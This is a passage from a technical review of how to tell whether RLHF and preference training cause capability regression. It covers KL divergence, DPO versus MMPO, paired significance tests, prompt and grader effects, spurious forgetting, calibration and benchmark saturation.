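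The direction of a change may matter as well as its size. In the same study, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score on the reasoning test BBH from 47.4% to 53.9%. Its base model scored 56.5%, so post-training had apparently lowered the score and fine-tuning partly reversed the loss.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, criticise the choice of prompts. They trained vision-language models on a series of recent tasks, including navigation and financial charts, and found substantial forgetting even with reinforcement learning. A KL penalty on the current task's prompts didn't prevent it. They argue that KL divergence on new prompts can stand in for forgetting only if the old and new tasks are similar. For old tasks, they prove a limit:

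$$\text{change in average reward}\;\le\; B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

$B$ is the range of possible rewards, which is 1 when the reward is accuracy. $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With 100-token answers and a $\bar D$ of 0.0001, accuracy can change by at most about 7 points. The formula gives only an upper limit, so accuracy may not fall even when $\bar D$ is larger.

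*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves, for an idealised model with one old and one new behaviour, that an objective resembling reinforcement learning preserves the old behaviour's share and limits how much the old behaviour drifts. In a similar simulation by Chen's team, however, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from the starting one. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the link between KL divergence and forgetting, so its conclusions about forgetting depend on that link.

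KL divergence therefore seems useful for telling light training from heavy training on the same task, but less reliable for ranking runs that moved the model by similar amounts. None of these studies tested the prediction with a reward based on human preferences.

### Preference training over five epochs

In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) followed preference training for longer than most studies do. They trained four models, from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, for five epochs on UltraFeedback and a second AI-labelled dataset. At each epoch they measured average accuracy on ten tests, including MMLU, ARC and WinoGrande, and the win rate over the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2.

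The MMPO paper compares its method with DPO. MMPO mainly raises the probability of both answers in a pair, giving more weight to the preferred one, and also increases the gap between them. DPO uses only the contrast between the answers, so it can raise the preferred answer's relative score while making both less likely. This may be one reason the methods affect general skills differently.

All the methods could lower the ten-test average by the fifth epoch. The drop was smallest for MMPO with $\beta$ = 0.01. At 8B, DPO's average had dropped more than that version of MMPO's after three epochs, even though DPO used a learning rate ten times lower. A low learning rate therefore doesn't guarantee a small drop when the methods differ. Because the method and learning rate changed together, their effects can't be separated in this comparison.

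The choice of checkpoint also mattered:

| Model and method | Highest test average | Test average at highest win rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B, MMPO | 46.69% | 43.93% | 67.32% |
| Llama3.2-1B, DPO | 47.67% | 43.74% | 51.45% |
| Llama3-8B, MMPO | 56.36% | 54.77% | 63.37% |
| Llama3-8B, DPO | 59.19% | 57.40% | 64.53% |

Each row covers all epochs and three values of $\beta$. For the 1B model trained with DPO, choosing the checkpoint with the highest win rate instead of the one with the highest test average lowers accuracy by almost four points. At 8B, DPO scores better in this table, although MMPO lost less after three epochs at $\beta=0.01$. Either method could look better at preserving general skills, depending on which checkpoints a paper compares.

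Najafi and Fyshe also found that accuracy at ranking held-out preference pairs was always highest at $\beta=0.01$, the lowest value they tried. In DPO, that value puts the weakest limit on how far the model moves from the reference model, so a developer who tunes only for preference accuracy may choose a setting that allows more regression.

### Comparing datasets at equal KL divergence

Preference datasets also differ in how far they move a model, which complicates every comparison between them. Dataset size was one such confound in Djuhera's runs, and label consistency could be another.

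Take two invented datasets, A and B, with the same starting model:

| Data and training | KL divergence from start | Change in maths score |
|---|---|---|
| A, one epoch | 2 | −1 point |
| B, one epoch | 8 | −4 points |
| A, four epochs | 8 | −4 points |

Datasets A and B lower the benchmark score equally at the same KL divergence. B seems four times as harmful after one epoch because it moved the model faster. If the model trained on A had lost only one point at a KL divergence of 8, the content of the data would be a better explanation.

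*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares algorithms in a similar way. It varies the KL coefficient for PPO and a new method, then compares their rewards at different KL divergences. The same approach would work for datasets, with benchmark scores plotted alongside reward. Each dataset needs several checkpoints, because one point per dataset isn't enough to tell whether two curves coincide.

Shenfeld and colleagues did something close to this when they trained their small network on two different sets of correct labels. The two sets produced different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but when they plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the two curves coincided. In that experiment, the choice of labels affected forgetting by changing how far training moved the network.

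That result also shows the limits of the method. If a dataset does harm because it moves the model further, comparing at equal KL divergence removes part of the effect under study. A developer choosing between datasets for a fixed training budget also needs to compare models after the same number of updates. The comparison at equal KL divergence shows whether the content of the data does harm beyond what the additional movement causes.

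Another option is to compare at equal reward, using the same reward model for both datasets. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, which is how much accuracy a model loses for a given improvement in preference. Kim's team came close to this comparison with their groups of human preference pairs. The groups with the smallest and largest reference margins gave equal preference gains but unequal benchmark losses, though they may still have moved the model by different amounts.

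A report of KL divergence should give its direction, the prompts used and whether the figure is per token or per answer. A value of 0.05 per token adds up to 10 over a 200-token answer. The developer should also measure KL divergence on benchmark-style prompts, since a small change on chat prompts doesn't rule out a larger one on maths.

The developer can test whether the benchmarks show no regression because training changed the model only slightly, by continuing the same run past the released checkpoint and repeating the benchmarks as KL divergence grows. If the scores then fall, stopping early probably prevented the regression. If they stay level after a much larger change, the small amount of training is a less likely explanation.

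## Check whether the test could have detected a loss

A benchmark score can stay about the same even after heavy training if the test is too small to detect the damage, or if it measures something the training didn't harm. A reader of a "no regression" report therefore needs to know how large a loss the test could have missed.

### Comparing the same two scores in two ways

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after RLHF, and its accuracy falls from 60% to 58%. To judge whether the fall could be due to chance, researchers compare it with its standard error, which is roughly how much the fall would vary if they used a different set of similar questions. They usually conclude that a change of less than about two standard errors could be chance.

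Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for two kinds of comparison. The simpler one treats the scores as independent, as if each checkpoint had answered its own 1,000 questions:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times 0.40}{1000}+\frac{0.58\times 0.42}{1000}}\approx 0.022$$

The standard error is 2.2 points, so the two-point fall is only 0.9 standard errors and could easily be chance.

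But both checkpoints answered the same questions. Suppose 60 answers went from right to wrong and 40 went from wrong to right. The other 900 results didn't change, so they add almost no noise to the comparison. With $L$ losses and $G$ gains on $n$ questions, the paired test statistic is:

$$z=\frac{L-G}{\sqrt{L+G-(L-G)^2/n}}=\frac{20}{\sqrt{99.6}}\approx 2.0$$

That is just past 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A developer who used the first method could truthfully report no significant regression, while one who used the second method on the same answers would find one.

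HumanEval has only 164 questions, so even a large loss on it may not be statistically significant. For models with about 50% accuracy, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that a difference must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. Averaging many answers to each question lowers the paired threshold to 2–4 points. Several HumanEval changes in Djuhera's runs were smaller than 8 points, so they could be due to chance.

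Wang also gives a rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired comparison is about $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$ on many tests, where $a$ is the accuracy and $n$ is the number of questions. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. By this rule, Mistral's seven-point fall in Liu's first run is about five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. The 1.8-point fall when Huang and Goyal trained LLaMA-2 on its own answers is only about 1.5 standard errors.

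These formulas assume that the questions are unrelated. In DROP, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of a DROP score tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If OpenAI used the same questions, then in an unpaired comparison the 175B model's few-shot loss of 7.5 points is still about four standard errors, but the 6B model's loss of 3.0 points is only about 1.6.

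Published standard errors may be too small for other reasons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines understate them by 40–60%. In that case, a reported test statistic of 2.0 should be between 0.8 and 1.2.

### Losses and gains that cancel out

Now suppose 80 answers go from right to wrong and 80 go from wrong to right. Accuracy stays at 60% and the paired statistic is zero, but the model fails 13% of the questions it used to answer correctly. If the losses are mostly in chemistry and the gains mostly in history, a chemist will notice a regression that average accuracy doesn't show.

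Qwen2.5-14B showed a similar pattern after instruction tuning. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* found that, after correcting for lucky guesses, the model lost 8.0% of the questions across the paper's tests and gained 8.9%. In maths it lost 6.2% and gained 17.8%, while in a category of sport and film questions it lost 14.0% and gained 5.3%. These figures cover all of the model's instruction tuning, so they don't isolate the effect of RLHF.

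Even without training, a model that samples its answers can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the questions. Two runs of that model on 1,000 questions would give about 167 losses and 167 gains, twice as many as in the example above.

The developer can measure this background rate by running the starting checkpoint twice. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* offers a rough substitute in INTELLECT-2, a model that its extra training seems to have barely changed. It lost 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4%. Qwen's losses are well above that, although a less accurate model probably varies more between runs. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that up to 25% of a benchmark's questions were right at some checkpoint during training but wrong at the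 end. Repeated testing could account for some of these, because a model that is unsure of an answer is more likely to get it right at least once when a team tests more checkpoints.

An unchanged average also has a margin of error. With 80 losses and 80 gains, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.5-point loss to a 2.5-point gain. Ruling out a loss of more than one point would take about 6,100 questions if answers changed at the same rate. A developer who wants to claim "no regression" should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then check that the interval excludes it.

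### An average over several benchmarks

Averaging over benchmarks can hide a loss in the same way, as it did in Liu's first run with Mistral. *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, the study that trained models to rely on retrieved text, gives more examples. These are its changes in points after reinforcement learning (RL) or SFT:

| Model and training | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | GSM8K | Mean |
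|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, RL | +3.5 | −0.1 | +3.0 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −4.6 | +0.3 |
| Llama-2-7b, SFT | +1.7 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +4.6 | +0.2 | −2.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-2-7b, RL | −0.4 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5, RL | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

In the first two rows, the mean rose but the model lost about a fifth of its GSM8K score. When Llama-2-7b was trained with RL, however, MMLU fell further than GSM8K. MMLU also has over ten times as many questions. By Wang's rule, its loss is therefore about six standard errors, against 1.6 for GSM8K, so a developer who checked only maths would have missed the clearer regression.

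### Prompts and scoring rules

The wording of a test prompt can change the score by more than RLHF does. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their released instruction-tuned versions. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned Llama3-70B scored 91.5% on GSM8K, about four points below its base model. Without examples, it was 32.7 points behind.

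This is surprising, because examples in the prompt usually help a base model more. Part of the gap may come from how Munjal's team tested the models. They counted a question as correct if any of 20 attempts succeeded, and the base models used a decoding method that tries different opening words. Both choices reward varied answers, which probably favoured the base models. Even so, a developer who used only one of the two prompts would reach a very different conclusion from one who used only the other.

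Answer extraction, the step in which a program finds the final answer in the model's reply, matters too. It lowered Mistral's GSM8K score in the Selective DPO experiment, and it had a large effect on Math-500, a set of competition problems. Munjal's team scored the same models with two grading programs:

| Model | Instruct minus base, standard grader | Instruct minus base, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
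| Qwen3-14B | −10.8 points | −0.8 points |
| Llama3-70B | +7.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Kimi-K2 | +0.4 points | −0.4 points |

With one grader, Qwen3-14B appears to have a large regression. With the other, it has almost none.

Chat templates can also affect test scores. A template adds the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, and each family of chat models trains with its own. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that adding the template lowered accuracy for all six models tested on 200 maths questions. Standard testing software can also combine a template with an unsuitable prompt. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) describes a version of MMLU-Pro that puts "Let's think step by step" where a Qwen model's answer should start, which prevents the model from using the part of the reply reserved for reasoning.

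On multiple-choice tests, the tester can read the model's written answer or skip it and compare the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as its first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) scored chat models on MMLU both ways:

| Chat model | Score from written answers | Score from first-token probabilities | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 50.8% | 30.2% | 20.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.1% | 34.9% | 8.2 |
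| Llama 2 13B | 47.6% | 40.2% | 7.4 |
| Mistral 7B (v0.2) | 53.6% | 53.2% | 0.4 |

Gemma's two scores differ by 20.6 points even though the weights are identical. That is as much as InstructGPT's 175B model lost on zero-shot SQuADv2. A chat model often starts with a phrase such as "The correct answer is", so its first-token probabilities for the letters may poorly predict the option it goes on to choose. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores were also more sensitive to the format of the prompt.

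First-token scoring can hide a loss as well as create one. If RLHF makes a model refuse a harmless question, the correct letter may still be the most probable of the four answer letters. The score then stays the same even though a user would get no answer.

Testing both checkpoints with the same prompt and scoring rule is a good default, but a single prompt may suit one checkpoint better. Repeating the test with several prompts and a second scoring rule helps, as does counting the replies from which the scoring program couldn't extract an answer. A regression that appears under only one combination of prompt and scoring rule is more likely to be a formatting problem.

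### Knowledge that is lost and knowledge that no longer comes out

A model may still store a fact that it no longer gives when asked. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) devised a way to distinguish this from losing the fact. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

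The team retrained the damaged model for one pass on half of the original questions, then tested it on the other half. The two halves didn't overlap, so retraining couldn't have taught the model the test answers. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the checkpoint at the end of training. Most of the facts were still in the weights, and the model only had to relearn how to do the task.

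Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a mechanism. They trained a model on two sets of biographies, A and B, and then on new people whose answers overlapped only with those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw A again, and then slowly declined. Their simplified model explains the collapse with this approximation:

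$$\frac{dh_{\text{old}}}{dt}\approx-\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}}$$

Here $h_{\text{old}}$ is the network's internal representation of an old fact, $\alpha$ measures how much all the facts have in common, and $\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so their representations all shift together. This pushes the model towards the new answers but preserves the differences between the old facts, which is why the model's recall of them can recover. Smaller changes that affect each fact differently build up more slowly and cause lasting loss.

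When the new answers overlapped with both A and B, recall of both sets declined steadily instead of collapsing and then recovering. Whether forgetting is reversible therefore depends partly on the new data. A team that ran its benchmark at the bottom of a temporary collapse would greatly overestimate the permanent loss.

Neither experiment used human preferences, but Zheng's test would be easy to apply to RLHF. The trlX team's 6.9B model, for example, lost most of its TriviaQA score after SFT on chat replies. A researcher could briefly train both that model and the base model on some TriviaQA questions with short answers, then test them on unrelated ones. The base model needs the same training because practice might raise its score too. If the two models then scored about the same, the original drop was mostly a change in how the SFT model answered. If a gap remained, the SFT model probably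 lost some knowledge.

An easier first test is to add solved examples to the prompt. If the score recovers, the knowledge is still there. If it doesn't, the result is less clear, since a few examples may not be enough to override a behavior that training strongly reinforced. Palit and colleagues also restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update, but this requires the weights from before and after training.

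### Confidence and variety

RLHF can make a model worse in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. One is calibration, or how well the model's confidence matches its chance of being right. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

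$n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. A model that is always 90% confident but right only 45% of the time has an ECE of 0.45.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared base models with their released instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro. These are four of the seven pairs:

| Model | Accuracy, base → instruct | ECE, base → instruct |
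|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% → 43.1% | 0.06 → 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% → 29.8% | 0.02 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% → 39.8% | 0.02 → 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% → 47.8% | 0.04 → 0.48 |

Qwen2.5-7B lost only half a point of accuracy, which most developers would call no regression, but its calibration error grew more than sevenfold. Calibration worsened in all seven pairs, while accuracy rose in three and fell in four. On the science test GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

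The comparison covers all post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the damage RLHF caused. Option probabilities can also differ from what a chat model would write, as the MMLU scores above show, so they may exaggerate the overconfidence a user would see. The damage is at least partly reversible. When Hu's team averaged Llama-3.1-8B's parameters from before and after post-training, giving the instruction-tuned version 70% of the weight, ECE on GPQA fell from 0.320 to 0.065. Accuracy was 33.0%, compared with 29.1% for the instruction-tuned model.

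The variety of a model's answers can fall too. Mingyi Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and measured how often all ten were essentially the same. This happened on 1.0% of questions for the Qwen3-14B base model and 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version. In a Mistral-based model with a public checkpoint for each stage, the share was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

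That sequence points to DPO as the main cause in the Mistral-based model, but the effect is small. The much larger change in Qwen can't be attributed to a particular training stage. The training recipe matters too, since a Tulu 3 model trained with DPO and verifiable rewards had a rate of only 0.5%. The figures also depend heavily on what counts as the same answer. In the study's main test of an aligned model, the share was 40% when answers were compared by overlapping word pairs and 79% when they were compared by meaning.

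Consistent answers are good when they're right, but when a model repeats a wrong answer, a user can't spot the mistake by asking again and looking for disagreement. Less variety can also make repeated attempts at a hard problem less useful, even if first-attempt accuracy doesn't change. A benchmark that scores one answer per question wouldn't detect either problem.

### Tests that are too easy

A test is saturated when nearly all its questions are easy for current models. The earlier formula for starting accuracy can overstate such a test's room to show a loss, because it assumes that every known answer is equally easy to lose. Suppose training halves the odds of a correct answer on every question. If the model started out getting each question right 99% of the time, its score would fall by only one point, to 98%, whereas on a harder test where it started at 60% per question, its score would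 fall by 17 points, to 43%.

GSM8K is close to saturation for large models. In the study by Munjal and colleagues, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 all scored between 91% and 98% with eight examples and 20 attempts, and the two versions of each model differed by 1 to 4 points. On MedCalc, a harder test of medical calculations, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-70B and Kimi-K2 scored 6.8 and 6.1 points below their base models, while DeepSeek-V3.1's scored 2.8 points above.

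The larger gaps on MedCalc are not clear evidence that harder tests reveal more, because the team gave no solved examples there. When the team also left examples out of the GSM8K prompt, the gaps for Llama3-70B and Kimi-K2 were over 30 points, much wider than on MedCalc. The prompt therefore made more difference than the difficulty of the test. A fair comparison would run the same two checkpoints on an easy and a hard test with the same prompt.

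Making familiar questions harder can make room for scores to differ again. Kimi-K2's instruction-tuned version scored 94.2% on Math-500 but 76.3% on Math-Perturb Hard, which alters those problems so that a memorised method no longer works. Testing the base model on the altered problems would show whether post-training had weakened the underlying skill.

Difficult tests are often small, however, and Wang argues that harder questions can't yet make up for the small number of questions. GPQA-Diamond has only 198. For a model with 50% accuracy, Wang's rule gives a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a single run could miss a loss of six points. Averaging many answers to each question or adding other difficult tests of the same skill would reduce that error.
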